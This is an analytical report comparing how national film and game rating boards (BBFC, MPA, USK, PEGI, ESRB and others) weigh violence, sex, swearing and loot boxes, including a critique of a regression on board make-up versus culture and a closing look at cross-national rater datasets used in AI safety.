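French and Italian ratings correlate weakly with almost all the content scores. The French correlations are 0.28 for sex, 0.37 for swearing and 0.22 for drugs, and the Italian ones are 0.38 for violence, 0.32 for swearing and 0.23 for drugs. Part of the reason is that French ratings hardly vary. Among the 1,012 films that Nayeem and colleagues collected, the most common French rating covers 72%, while the most common Brazilian rating covers only 31%. But this lack of variation can't fully explain the weak French correlations. If the French board judged purely on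 sex, the sex scores followed a bell curve and the 72% were the mildest films, the correlation with sex would still be about 0.75. French ratings must also depend on a mixture of things, or on something that Follows didn't score, or be rather erratic.

The extremes of these rankings may be unreliable, because Follows had fewer than 1,000 ratings for four countries: Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Austria. The Emirates rank last for violence, at 0.37. Thailand ties for first for drugs, at 0.49, in Follows's *Which nations rate drug content in movies most harshly*. Even with 1,000 films, a correlation of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so small differences in rank mean little.

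### The United States and sex

The two studies differ on how much sex matters to the American board. Price and colleagues put the US in the top group with the Asian countries, but in Follows's figures the American correlation (0.44) equals the British one and is lower than those of Ireland (0.53), Canada (0.52) and Mexico (0.51).

The weight that American ratings give to swearing might explain this. In *Which countries are most offended by swearing in films?*, Follows reports a correlation of 0.67 for the US, the joint highest with South Africa, which fits Price and colleagues' finding about profanity. When a board weights profanity heavily, its ratings correlate less with everything else, so this could hide a strong American reaction to sex. But Ireland's correlation for swearing is almost the same, at 0.66, and its correlation for sex is still higher than that of the US.

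A more likely but untested explanation is that the studies looked at different parts of the rating scale. Price and colleagues examined what leads to a mature rating, which in the US presumably means the step from PG-13 to R, while Follows's correlation covers the whole scale. The American board could react strongly to sex at that one step and weakly elsewhere. Also, almost no film gets an NC-17, so a mildly sexual R film and a very explicit film usually get the same rating, which weakens the correlation.

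The content scores don't seem to be the cause. Follows based them partly on information published by the American and British boards. If that had any effect, it probably made American ratings look more closely tied to content than they are.

### New Zealand's official comparison

A New Zealand comparison gives some support to the idea that the R threshold matters. The Hub's *Comparing classifications 2010 & 2011* (2013), a summary on a government research site, compares New Zealand's ratings with those of several other jurisdictions. It covers 228 films and 128 games, and 99 of the films and 115 of the games were classified in every jurisdiction. The analysts ranked the categories by restrictiveness and gave each a score. A category that admits younger children with a parent generally scored lower than one that bars them by law.

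The American comparison used 134 films, 91% of which were rated R in the US. Eighteen of the 134 were rated only M in New Zealand, an advisory rating that restricts nobody. The analysts thought the most likely reason was that the two systems treat sexual content differently. A separate group of 18 films received New Zealand's R18, its strictest category short of a ban, and the American board rated all of them R. They included *Drive*, *Saw 3D*, *The Human Centipede* and *Harry Brown*, which are all violent thrillers or horror films. The American R therefore covers both films that any New Zealand child may legally see and films that only adults there may see.

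Singapore was stricter than New Zealand on films, for a similar reason. New Zealand rated some films only M, while Singapore's board restricted them to viewers over 16, 18 or 21. Many of these films contained sexual references or other sexual material, which agrees with the high Singaporean correlation for sex. But the analysts judged the reasons themselves and don't report scoring the content of each film.

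The largest disagreement was with Australia, and it had little to do with the films' content. Of 224 films, 97 were off limits to under-16s in New Zealand but rated MA15+ in Australia, where younger teenagers can go with a parent. New Zealand has an equivalent category, RP16, but used it for only one film in the period, *127 Hours*, after a review board overturned the original R16. In Ontario, where a similar category called 14A is common, only three of 180 films were closed to children altogether. The more direct explanation for these differences is that the Australian and Ontario systems leave more decisions to parents, though a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that Australians and Ontarians tolerate more violence or sex.

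Games show the effect of legal force even more clearly. New Zealand's analysts found that the ESRB system was less restrictive than New Zealand's when applied in the United States, but about as restrictive when applied in Ontario. Content norms cannot explain this gap, because the ESRB decides the ratings in both places. The difference is that Ontario enforces them.

When the analysts took enforcement into account, they classed the ratings of 71% of the games as relatively consistent between New Zealand and Ontario. New Zealand was much stricter than PEGI where PEGI's ratings were only advisory. It was also stricter than the ESRB on milder games. Of the 19 games the ESRB rated T, 15 were legally restricted in New Zealand.

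Singapore scored as less restrictive than New Zealand on games overall, even though it reserved 67 games for adults and New Zealand reserved only 28. Of the 62 games that New Zealand rated R16, Singapore restricted half to people aged 18 and over. The analysts suspected that unrated games had skewed the overall score, since Singapore approves some games for distribution without classifying them. A board's average strictness is close to useless here because it depends on how the analyst scores missing ratings.

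### Top-selling games in three systems

The most detailed study of matched games avoids some of these problems by comparing three industry-run systems in Western democracies. Dogruel and Joeckel (2013), in *Video game rating systems in the US and Europe*, took the 50 best-selling games in each region for each year from 2008 to 2010. After removing duplicates, they had 186 titles, though the abstract gives 182. They looked up each title's USK, PEGI and ESRB ratings.

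The rank correlation between two boards' orderings of the games is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.946 between the ESRB and PEGI, 0.869 between the USK and the ESRB, and 0.860 between the USK and PEGI.

These figures show less agreement than they seem to, because about half of the titles were in the lowest category that each board used. If two boards agreed exactly on which half of the games was harmless but ranked the other half at random, their rank correlation would still be about 0.86, the same as the actual figure for the USK and PEGI. The real boards surely agreed more than that on the stronger games and a little less on the mild ones. Still, much of the correlation comes from agreement that a party game is milder than a shooter, and we can learn little about norms from that.

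Dogruel and Joeckel also worked out what share of the best-sellers each system considered suitable at each age.

| Child's age | USK | PEGI | ESRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.3% | 55.1% | 50.8% |
| 12 | 67.6% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| 14 | 67.6% | 66.5% | 74.1% |
| 16 | 76.3% | 78.4% | 74.1% |
| 17 | 76.3% | 78.4% | 100% |

The American system is the strictest of the three for an eight-year-old and the most lenient for a fourteen-year-old, so no single number could describe its overall strictness. Much of this pattern comes from the ages at which the rating categories start. The ESRB's T (Teen) category starts at 13 and its M (Mature) category at 17, whereas the European boards have steps at 12, 16 and 18. The American figure reaches 100 per cent at 17 because M games become available at that age and none of the best-sellers was rated AO (Adults Only).

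Dogruel and Joeckel examined how much the differences would matter to players, using surveys in which 12- and 13-year-olds named their three favourite games. Among the 256 German children who named any, 24.6% listed at least one game that the USK rated above their age. The figure would have been 23.8% under PEGI's ratings and 16% under the ESRB's. Among 308 American children, it was 28.1% under the ESRB's ratings, 33.8% under the USK's and 32.1% under PEGI's. These differences among the American figures were small enough to be due to chance.

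Switching from German to American ratings would change the result for about one in twelve of the German children. The researchers did not count T-rated games as unsuitable for 12-year-olds, which made the ESRB look slightly more lenient than it is.

### Strong violence, mild violence and sex

Content descriptors are short labels, such as "blood" or "strong language", that give buyers the reasons for a game's rating. Comparing them can show whether two boards noticed the same things. Dogruel and Joeckel compared the PEGI and ESRB labels on 172 of the best-sellers.

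| ESRB label | Games with the label | Of these, games with a matching PEGI label |
|---|---|---|
| Intense violence | 32 | 32 |
| Blood (any kind) | 57 | 57 |
| Violence | 37 | 34 |
| Cartoon violence | 29 | 11 |
| Strong language | 36 | 31 |
| Milder language | 45 | 14 |

The two boards label nearly the same games for strong violence and strong language, but the ESRB is far more likely to label mild content.

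The boards' labels for sex hardly overlap. PEGI used its sex label on only five of the games, and the ESRB labeled just one of those five for sexual content. There was no statistical association between the two boards' sex labels. Dogruel and Joeckel attribute this to different ideas of what counts as sexual. They say that Europeans wouldn't label a scene of fully clothed adults kissing, and that they accept partial nudity even in children's games.

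Five games are a small sample, however, and boards also differ on matters of fact, such as whether a game sells random items. *Beneath the label*, a study of warnings for paid random items, found that 60.6% of the games labelled by either PEGI or the ESRB lacked the other's label, or 16.1% by a fairer method of counting. Even the lower figure suggests that some mismatches in labels come from mistakes or differences in procedure rather than taste. The sexual labels differ too much for that to be the full explanation, but it weakens any argument based on a handful of games.

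Individual games can show much larger gaps than the averages. The shooters *Call of Duty* and *Call of Duty 2* got a T from the ESRB, a 16 from PEGI and an 18 from the USK. *The Sims 2*, an earlier game in the series that opened this report, also got a T in America, partly for sexual themes. PEGI gave it a 7, with a label for violence and none for sex, and the USK gave it a 0. In ages, the double difference between the USK and the ESRB for *Call of Duty 2* and *The Sims 2* is

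$$(18-13)-(0-13) = 18 \text{ years}.$$

The breadth of the T category does not explain why both games received it. The distributions of ratings on the best-seller list imply that at least eleven of the games had an E or E10+ from the ESRB and a rating above 0 from the USK. Each of those eleven had a lower age rating than *The Sims 2* in America and a higher one in Germany, and coarse categories could not produce that reversal.

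The gap over *The Sims* later narrowed. PEGI gave *The Sims 3* a 12 and, like the ESRB, a label for sexual content, while the USK raised its rating to 6. Each board gave *The Sims 4* the same age rating as *The Sims 3*. The ratings alone don't show whether PEGI changed its standards or the game had changed.

A better test would add a sex scene to a game and change nothing else. Something close to this happened in 2005, when a modification called Hot Coffee gave players of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* access to such a scene. The ESRB temporarily raised the game's rating from M to AO, and Australia revoked its classification. The British raters who worked on PEGI left their rating unchanged. According to Game Developer's *Rated and Willing* (2005), the game already had an 18 for violence, so its rating could not go up. But Laurie Hall, who ran the British ratings body, said he didn't think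 the raters would have raised it even if they could, because people in Britain considered that sort of thing mild.

Hall's account of Europe matches the later statistics well. The Game Developer article describes Britain as particularly concerned about bad language, and Scandinavia as very liberal about sex but much more restrictive about violence. Jürgen Hilse, who represented the German states at the USK, said that Americans focused on sex and bad language, whereas "violence dominates our concerns" in Germany. Hall and Hilse had watched the decisions being made, and neither could have been influenced by studies published years later, though raters may repeat the same national stereotypes as everyone else.

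### Football games since 2020

Recent comparisons of game ratings mostly concern loot boxes, the paid random items that resemble gambling. In *Is loot box presence in video games being correctly and consistently labelled?*, Xiao reviewed all the decisions that the USK, ESRB and PEGI made in 2023, but only to check loot box labels. As a result, there is little new evidence about violence or sex, and the most striking recent disagreements are about football games.

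Electronic Arts' football games, first called *FIFA* and now *EA Sports FC*, used to get the lowest rating from the USK, PEGI and the ESRB. Since January 2023, German law has required the USK to consider gambling-like features. That year's game, *EA Sports FC 24*, got a 12 in Germany, while PEGI stayed at 3 and the ESRB at E, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Loot box State of Play 2023*. PEGI then changed its own rules and rated *FC 27* 16, up from the series' usual 3, as Raisbeck (2026) reports in *FC 27 age rating explained*.

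PEGI was nine years more lenient than Germany in 2023, but within three years its age rating was four years higher than the German rating of *FC 24*. The rule change determined the size and timing of this jump, though European views on gambling for children may also have shifted.

According to Steininger's *Paid Random Items* (2026), PEGI's reclassification of older games covers digital-only titles. VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) lists *Pokémon Go* among the affected games. Some PEGI ratings collected before October are therefore now wrong, mostly those for games popular with children.

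*What are the odds?* compared the age ratings of 39 phone games in Apple's Chinese and British stores and found that 13 differed. Nine were higher in China and four in Britain. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time, so the sample doesn't show that China is stricter. It is also unclear whether the differences have much to do with either country. According to *QwenSafe*, the same app can get very different ratings on Apple's and Android's stores because its developer answers a different questionnaire for each. For one app, the reasons given for the Android rating were simulated gambling and in-game purchases, while those for the Apple rating included sexual content, alcohol and tobacco.

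### Where the evidence runs out

The three Western systems agree more than they differ on games, but there is no equally clear figure for films. Studies using different methods repeatedly find that Scandinavian boards are strict about violence and relaxed about sex, and that American boards are unusually concerned with profanity and sexual content. The German emphasis on violence is well supported for games. For films, Follows found a low German correlation for sex (0.28), which is consistent with that emphasis but proves little without a matching figure for violence.

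Most of this evidence comes from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Dogruel and Joeckel chose to compare similar Western systems and suggested studying Japan's board, CERO, next because Japanese gaming culture is so distinct. They also mentioned Iran, whose government had recently introduced game ratings based on Islamic values.

The evidence on CERO consists largely of single examples. NEC Retro's *Computer Entertainment Rating Organization*, a page on a fan wiki, gives two. It lists the role-playing game *Shin Megami Tensei III: Nocturne* with CERO's all-ages A, a PEGI 12 and an American M, which would be a large disagreement. But *No More Heroes* has CERO's D, for ages 17 and up, a PEGI 16 and an M, which are nearly the same rating. Two examples that weren't chosen systematically can't show which result is typical.

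There is hardly more evidence for South Korea. Follows found a correlation of 0.61 between its ratings and swearing, equal to Australia's, and the Follows article on drugs puts South Korea in the top group, with a correlation of 0.49. A proper estimate should now be possible, at least for language, because the films that Nayeem and colleagues collected all have Korean ratings and the collection includes Kids-In-Mind's counts of swearing. These data could be used to fit the ordered model to all ten boards. Estimates for violence and sex would need further content scores.

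That collection contains no country from Africa, the Middle East or South Asia. Follows's data cover more of the world, but two of his four smallest samples are from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and South Africa is the only African country whose results he discusses.

Adding more films would not fill these gaps, because the films were scored only for things that American and British parents worry about. Price and colleagues relied on American review services, while Follows scored the versions released in the US and the UK, using mostly American and British sources. The ratings of a board that objected mainly to blasphemy or to same-sex couples would correlate only weakly with violence, sex and swearing, so the board might look tolerant in all of these rankings. The Emirates have low figures for both violence (0.37) and swearing (0.46). The censors there could be relaxed about both,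 but strictness about something that nobody scored would produce the same result.

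## Do the disagreements reflect culture or the boards themselves?

Leenders and Eliashberg examined whether national culture or the make-up of film boards explains why some boards are stricter than others. Their results point more strongly to the make-up of the boards. But they had data from only nine countries, and several of the possible causes tend to occur together in them.

Their data consist of 1,076 ratings of mainstream films, mostly from Hollywood, released between April 1996 and the end of 2000.

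| Country | Average minimum age | Experts on board | Board size | Masculinity | Individualism | Uncertainty avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.14 | no | 11 | 62 | 91 | 46 |
| Australia | 12.99 | no | 5 | 61 | 90 | 51 |
| United Kingdom | 12.81 | no | 2 | 66 | 89 | 35 |
| Germany | 10.76 | no | 7 | 66 | 67 | 65 |
| Sweden | 10.61 | no | 2 | 5 | 71 | 29 |
| Hong Kong | 10.38 | no | 9 | 57 | 25 | 29 |
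| Spain | 7.70 | no | 7 | 42 | 65 | 86 |
| Italy | 2.69 | yes | 7 | 70 | 76 | 75 |
| France | 1.55 | yes | 7 | 43 | 71 | 86 |

The last three columns are national culture scores from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Uncertainty avoidance is the extent to which people feel threatened by unknown situations. Individualism is high where social ties are loose and people mainly look after themselves and their families. Masculinity is high where people expect men to be assertive, competitive and tough, and value wealth and success more than equality and helping others. Leenders and Eliashberg left out Hofstede's other dimensions because these three seemed closest to attitudes towards risk.

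The French and Italian averages conflict with the percentages in the paper's text. The mildest French restriction counts as 12, so an average of 1.55 means that at least 87% of the films were open to everyone, but the text gives 66%. Italy's average implies at least 81%, but the text gives 19%. The 19% is probably the share of films that were restricted, since a rating of 14 for five of 26 films, with the rest open to everyone, would produce both that percentage and the average of 2.69. The French discrepancy has no obvious explanation, though France would be more lenient than Spain on either figure.

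Leenders and Eliashberg then regressed the ratings on the films' content, the boards' make-up and the three cultural scores. The last column below shows each coefficient multiplied by the largest difference among the nine countries.

| Trait | Effect on the rating, in years | Largest gap it predicts between two countries |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the board | −8.31 | 8.3 |
| Individualism, per point | +0.08 | 5.3 |
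| Uncertainty avoidance, per point | −0.05 | 2.9 |
| Board size, per member | +0.21 | 1.9 |
| Masculinity, per point | +0.02 | 1.3 |
| Industry representation | +0.38 | 0.4 |

Every board trait except industry representation is statistically significant. For comparison, violence in a film adds about 3.0 years to its rating and sex about 1.7. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that having paediatricians, psychologists or sociologists on the board affects a film's rating more than any of its content does.

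Leenders and Eliashberg had expected boards of laypeople to be stricter. They argue that laypeople tend to imagine the worst case, especially when they identify with those at risk, as parents do with children. They also cite evidence that lay jurors punish more severely than professional judges.

They offered two opposite predictions about culture. If boards compensate for risky behaviour in their societies, they should be strict in masculine and individualistic countries and lenient in uncertainty-avoidant ones. The pattern should be reversed if boards share their public's outlook. The results fit the first prediction. Hofstede had similarly found that, among 14 Western European countries, those with higher uncertainty avoidance had more lenient speed limits.

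If the compensation theory is right, a lenient board may indicate a cautious public, which would make it harder to infer public values from ratings. Leenders and Eliashberg acknowledge that they couldn't observe the mechanism, and either pattern would have counted as an effect of culture.

### Six explanations for nine countries

The regression uses six traits and an intercept to explain the differences between nine countries, which leaves only two degrees of freedom. On average, six columns of random numbers would explain three-quarters of the variation among the nine country averages. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that these are the right six traits.

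The significance tests look much more impressive than this because the model has no term for whatever else is peculiar to a country. A fuller version would be

$$R_{ib} = \gamma + u_i + \sum_k \beta_k x_{ik} + \sum_m \delta_m z_{bm} + c_b + e_{ib},$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the content of film $i$, $u_i$ is any other severity that all boards see in it, and $z_{bm}$ are the six traits of board $b$ and its country. The term $c_b$ covers everything else about that country, such as its law. Leenders and Eliashberg's model omits $c_b$, so it treats 157 Australian ratings as 157 pieces of evidence about the effect of Australian individualism, when there is only one Australia.

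A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. With about 120 films per country and a residual standard deviation of 3.1 years, the model in effect treats each country's average as accurate to about 0.3 years. If boards with the same six traits still typically differed by 1.5 years, the uncertainty about each country would be about five times as large. The t-values would fall from 11.6 to about 2.2 for individualism and from 21.9 to about 4.2 for experts. With two degrees of freedom, a t-value must exceed 4.3 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so neither would be significant, though experts would come close. Leenders and Eliashberg say they had too little country-level data for a hierarchical analysis.

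The table of countries still provides a decent argument against Hofstede's dimensions as the main cause of the disagreements. France and Spain have almost identical scores and boards of the same size, but their average ratings are 6.2 years apart. Italy and Germany also have fairly similar scores, and both have boards of seven, but their averages differ by 8.1 years. In both pairs, only the more lenient country has experts on its board.

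France and Italy are also the only two of the nine countries with no category between "all ages" and 12 in Leenders and Eliashberg's coding. A film rated PG in the UK, which counts as 10, must count as either 0 or at least 12 in France. A variable for this missing category would be identical to the variable for experts, so no regression on these nine countries could separate their effects. The missing category can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the films in the English-speaking countries were rated 14 or above, and the French board could have given those films a 12 or a 16 but mostly didn't. Still, the figure of 8.3 years for experts could easily be much too large.

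Individualism has a similar problem. The three highest scores belong to the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, which also share a language, much of their legal tradition and the PG category. PG bars nobody, but counting it as 10 raises the averages of these same three countries. Hong Kong is the only place with a score below 65, so it also has a large influence on the estimate.

Leenders and Eliashberg checked their results in several ways. For instance, when they replaced the cultural scores with economic and demographic data, the coefficients for content and board make-up showed the same pattern. This is more reassuring about content, for which they had many films, than about experts, for which all the evidence still comes from the same two countries.

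### Law, history and money

Spain's leniency may have a political origin. The country had heavy censorship under a dictatorship that ended in 1975, and Leenders and Eliashberg suggest that most Spaniards came to oppose censorship of any kind. Spanish cinemas rarely asked for proof of age, and only 14% of the films in the sample were rated 14 or above in Spain, compared with 30% in Germany. Dislike of censorship is a public value about what the authorities may do, so Spaniards could hold it and still mind violence or sex as much as Germans do.

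The French board has a record of rating local films leniently, and the state often subsidises those films for cultural reasons. But that leniency can't explain much of the French average, because nearly all the films in the sample came from Hollywood.

Law has a more direct effect on game ratings. Elternguide.online explains that German raters gave *EA Sports FC 24* an age rating of 12 because of "pressure to act" and random purchases, two factors the rules did not let them consider before 2023. In *Entertainment Software Self-Regulation Body*, an interview published by game, the German games industry association, the USK's managing director says that her organisation developed the new criteria with the state ministries responsible for protecting minors.

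PEGI then used the German system as a model for its own loot box rule, according to heise online's *Inspired by USK*. So if German and PEGI ratings of football games are now closer together, one reason is that PEGI copied the German board. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Societies that borrow from one another are not independent cases, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence for a common cause.

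Money could also affect ratings. Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG* reports that an average PG-13 film earns 76% more than an average R film. This comparison is unadjusted, and studios presumably aim many of their most expensive films at PG-13. After controlling for budget, stars, genre and number of screens, Leenders and Eliashberg found that a rating four years higher, the step from PG-13 to R, was associated with an opening weekend about 18% smaller. They found no clear effect on total takings.

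In *The Ratings Game*, David Waguespack and Olav Sorenson found that the American board rated films from MPA members more leniently than films with the same level of content from independent distributors. Films by well-connected producers and directors also got more lenient ratings, while directors with a history of R-rated films got stricter ones, according to a summary from the University of Maryland's Smith School (2010). American norms about sex and violence can't explain these differences, because all the films were rated for the same public.

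It is less clear what does explain them. Under the Classification and Rating Administration's *Classification and Rating Rules*, the studios take no part in rating individual films, but the board depends on fees from the companies that submit films, which vary with the film's cost and the company's income. Sorenson speculated to the Yale Alumni Magazine that raters might be star-struck or feel under pressure. Large studios may also be better at keeping films just short of an R rating. Leniency towards the big studios can't explain the high American average in Leenders and Eliashberg's data, since it would have lowered that average.

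Leenders and Eliashberg found no significant effect of industry representation across countries. They also found none when they tested separately for industry involvement limited to appeals and for an industry role in choosing the board's members. But the industry had some role in only four of the nine countries, so these tests can't rule out an influence.

It is also becoming harder to say who sets a board's ratings. The BBFC (2026) reports that it classified a record 1,315 cinema films in 2025. But Netflix has rated its own programmes in partnership with the BBFC for five years, and Prime Video has now moved to a similar arrangement. The BBFC also used an AI tool for the first time, to help classify the HBO Max catalogue before the service's British launch in March 2026. A British 15 on a streaming service may therefore come from a different process than a 15 in a cinema, even though viewers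 see the same symbol.

### Disagreement without a difference in culture

Culture probably doesn't explain most of the disagreements, because many remain even when two ratings are meant for the same public or when the boards only have to answer a factual question.

According to *QwenSafe*, the phone game *The Sims FreePlay* is rated R18+ on Android and 15+ on Apple's store in Australia, with identical screenshots. The developer answers a different questionnaire for each store, and only Apple's listing includes sexual content, alcohol and tobacco among the reasons for its rating. The Android questionnaire comes from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), whose software turns the answers into a rating for each region.

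Culture might explain the difference in age ratings. Apple uses one central rating system with some regional exceptions, so the 15+ could reflect an American judgement and the R18+ an Australian one. But culture doesn't explain why only one of the listings mentions alcohol, since the game presumably has the same drinks on both kinds of phone.

*QwenSafe* uses this case as an illustration and doesn't estimate how common such gaps are. The direction of the gaps also varies. The paper cites a Canadian child protection centre's finding that Google's store often rates apps "Teen" when Apple's rates them 17+.

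Loot box labels provide a larger test. The ESRB and PEGI both began labelling games with paid random items in April 2020, using almost the same definition. In *Beneath the label*, Xiao found 66 games that both boards had rated and at least one had labelled. The boards disagreed about 40 of them (the 60.6% mentioned earlier). Xiao then asked both boards to explain each disagreement.

| Explanation | Games |
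|---|---|
| The game's rating was older than the label | 30 |
| The game contained no loot boxes, or probably none | 4 |
| The publisher blocked the loot boxes in Europe | 1 |
| The board missed a chance to add the label when the game was resubmitted | 4 |
| The board admitted a plain labelling error | 1 |

Xiao counted only the last two rows as failures. After he removed the other 35 games, 31 remained, and the boards disagreed about five of them (16.1%). With so few games, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. The ESRB also disputes three of the five cases.

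Most of the disagreement came from how the two boards handle older games. PEGI invites publishers twice a year to add the loot box label to them, whereas the ESRB doesn't label games retroactively. In 35 of the 40 mismatches, the ESRB's label was the missing one. The mismatches are therefore weak evidence that Europeans worry more about loot boxes than Americans do.

The data also changed between January and February 2023, while Xiao was studying them. In a second study, he found that 71 of 100 phone games with loot boxes had no label disclosing them on Google's store. He sent the IARC a list of these and 13 others, and within weeks 77 of the 84 games had the label.

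These error rates don't apply directly to judgements about violence or sex, because a label is simpler than an age rating. Judging how frightening a scene is leaves more room for disagreement, both between cultures and between raters in the same office.

### What parents think of the ratings

Boards regularly consult the public, which is a good reason to think their ratings reflect more than their own habits. The BBFC updates its guidelines every four to five years after a large consultation. For the latest update, it consulted 12,000 people during 2023 through a survey, focus groups, film screenings and an online community for discussing sexual violence. Participants saw material from a pool of 33 feature films, 28 trailers and 151 clips.

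According to the BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences*, 87% of parents and caregivers agreed with its ratings all or most of the time. The rule changes that followed, which took effect in May 2024, are more interesting because they show public opinion moving specific thresholds in a national rating system. People wanted more caution about sex scenes at the border between 12A and 15, so some scenes that used to get a 12A are now more likely to get a 15. They had become more relaxed about cannabis, so the BBFC loosened its rules on it at 12A. Particularly intense violence may now bring a higher rating in any category.

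The BBFC still decides which opinions to act on. It relaxed its approach to solvent misuse partly because experts agreed with the public, and it is unclear whether it would have done so otherwise. Opinion can also shift for several years before the next consultation, though the board does some research in between. In the BBFC's *Nearly nine in ten say anime poses a child protection risk* (December 2025), audiences agreed with its anime ratings in nine out of ten cases.

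In November 2025, the Motion Picture Association's rating arm commissioned a survey of 1,502 American parents with children aged 5 to 16. The association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026) reports that 83% considered the ratings accurate and 85% said the films they had seen in the past year were rated appropriately. Of the 220 parents who had seen a film they considered wrongly rated, 72% thought the rating was too soft and 12% thought it was too harsh.

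The survey also included an exercise that comes close to measuring parents' own content weights. Each parent rated 16 imaginary films, whose descriptions varied in violence, nudity and language, on a scale from 1 (G) to 100 (NC-17), with PG-13 starting at 37. A film with none of the three scored 33 on average. Adding a nude painting or sculpture raised the score to 39, which is in the PG-13 range, and brief nudity such as bare breasts raised it to 52. Nudity had the largest effect overall, followed by violence and then language.

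This ranking doesn't necessarily contradict the studies of actual ratings, which found that the American board gives unusual weight to profanity, because the exercise used only milder swear words. In a separate question, 43% of parents considered the F-word appropriate in a PG-13 film, while 94% accepted it in an R. Parents may worry less about swearing than about sex and still want the strongest words kept out of PG-13, so the survey doesn't show that they disagree with the board.

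Concern about sexual content was also similar across the country, ranging from 56% to 61% in nine regions. This is some evidence of a national norm, although New England had only 55 respondents.

Surveys like these can check whether a board has set a particular threshold roughly where its own public would, but they are much weaker evidence about why two countries' ratings differ. The MPA asked parents what would be appropriate "based on your experience" with PG and PG-13. Many of them have presumably used those categories since childhood, so some of their agreement with the board must come from having learned its system. British and American parents both mostly approve of their own country's ratings, but on the 135 films that Leenders and Eliashberg could match, the American average was 1.1 years higher. Approval would be high whether each board follows local norms or parents get used to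 whatever their board does. Neither survey asked parents to judge another country's ratings, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### How to separate the two

A change in a board's rules can show how much the rules matter, provided that the public stays roughly the same. PEGI recently changed its rules and gave *EA Sports FC 27* a 16 rating. Kicevski (2026), in *EA Sports FC 27 Gets PEGI 16*, points out that *FC 25* is still rated 3, although PEGI lists paid random items for that game too. European parents' views on football games surely didn't change enough within two editions to explain the difference.

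Reforms are not always independent of opinion, of course. Legislators and boards may tighten a rule because people have been worrying about something for years, in which case the rating jumps all at once after a gradual change in norms. Comparing the reformed board with one that kept its rules helps somewhat. For films or games that both boards have rated, the effect of the reform would be

$$\Delta = (\bar R_{b,\text{after}} - \bar R_{b,\text{before}}) - (\bar R_{c,\text{after}} - \bar R_{c,\text{before}}),$$

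where $\bar R$ is an average rating, $b$ is the board that changed and $c$ is the board that didn't. Subtracting the second difference removes trends that affect both countries, such as a run of more violent films.

The most useful reform for testing Leenders and Eliashberg's main result would be for a lay board to add child psychologists while keeping its rating categories. If experts cause as much leniency as the regression suggests, the board's age ratings should fall by about eight years. If the French and Italian averages are low because of those countries' rating categories or cultures, ratings should barely change. The new panel could also re-rate a sample of old films without knowing the original decisions, which would avoid waiting for new releases.

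An experiment could go further by having American and British raters each rate the same films twice, once under the MPA's rules and once under the BBFC's, with a long gap in between. If both groups' ratings changed with the rulebook, that would be an effect of the institution. A difference between American and British raters using the same rules would be better evidence of culture. With 40 films and the residual variation in Leenders and Eliashberg's data, each effect could be estimated to within about half a year. The experiment would need a good number of raters from each country, since two or three people might happen to be unusually strict.

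Phone games make it easier to isolate the written rules. Under the IARC system, the developer answers one set of questions, and those answers determine the rating in every region. *Guns of Glory*, for example, is rated E10+ in the United States and 7 in Denmark. Some casino-style games are rated Teen in the United States and 18 in Europe, because PEGI decided in 2020 to give an 18 to all new games with simulated gambling. No panel watches these games before they are rated, so the differences can't come from raters' taste or mood. If the IARC allowed it, a researcher could submit invented sets of answers and map exactly where the regions' rules differ. This would not show whether the rules match what people in each region think.

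For films, the obvious improvement is to include more countries and restore the missing term $c_b$. With the 44 countries in Follows's ratings, the same six traits would leave 37 degrees of freedom instead of two, and it should be possible to find boards that have both experts and a category for younger children. Somebody would first have to find out who sat on each board, and when.

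## How do board ratings compare with asking people in each country directly?

Researchers can also ask people in several countries directly to judge the same text, image or AI reply. With many raters per country, they can tell whether a strict judgment reflects the country or just the individual rater. Most of this research comes from social media moderation and AI safety, so it rarely involves films or games.

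In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content. Each person saw a random half of the list. For each item, they named the fine they would impose on whoever posted it and the sum Facebook should spend on removing it immediately. They could enter any amount, so their answers measured the size of the gaps between harms as well as their order. In all eight countries, severity rose roughly exponentially from the mildest harm to the worst, but the countries ranked the harms differently. To make the currencies comparable, the researchers rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 550,000. This rescaling largely removed differences in overall strictness, much as a double difference does for board ratings.

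*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger dataset, D3, in which 4,309 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social media comments on a five-point scale. *D3CODE* (2024), which documents the data, groups the countries into eight regions of two to four countries each. Regional averages ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China and some of its neighbours) to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Country explained 2.9% of the variance and region 0.7%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%. All raters worked in English and had to be fluent in it, so those in Brazil and Egypt, for example, may not have been typical of their countries.

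For CREHate, a 2024 dataset, people from five countries judged 1,580 English posts for hate speech. For PRISM, also from 2024, 1,303 people born in 69 countries talked to chatbots and rated the replies. PRISM is the closest to ordinary chatbot use, but each person rated only their own conversations, so it has no equivalent of a film or game rated in several countries.

### Eight datasets together

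Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that reported both where the raters came from and demographic details such as age and gender. They found eight, including the four above. Two of the others, DIVE and CulturalFrames, contain judgements of AI-generated images. DICES-990 contains chatbot conversations rated by people in the United States and India. The eighth, NLPositionality, covers hate speech, but 97% of its raters belong to a single cultural zone.

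Saakyan and colleagues used the additive model described earlier, with individual raters in place of boards and an extra term for the rater's cultural zone. They first fitted it without the zone term, then measured how much the variance between raters fell when they added it. They did the same with age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

| Dataset | Material | Variance between raters explained by zone | Explained by demographics |
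|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | AI images | 18.43% | 4.43% |
| DICES-990 | chatbot conversations | 7.61% | 7.41% |
| D3 | online comments | 5.22% | 0.80% |
| Jiang and colleagues | descriptions of harmful posts | 3.26% | 1.59% |
| DIVE | AI images | 2.56% | 8.90% |
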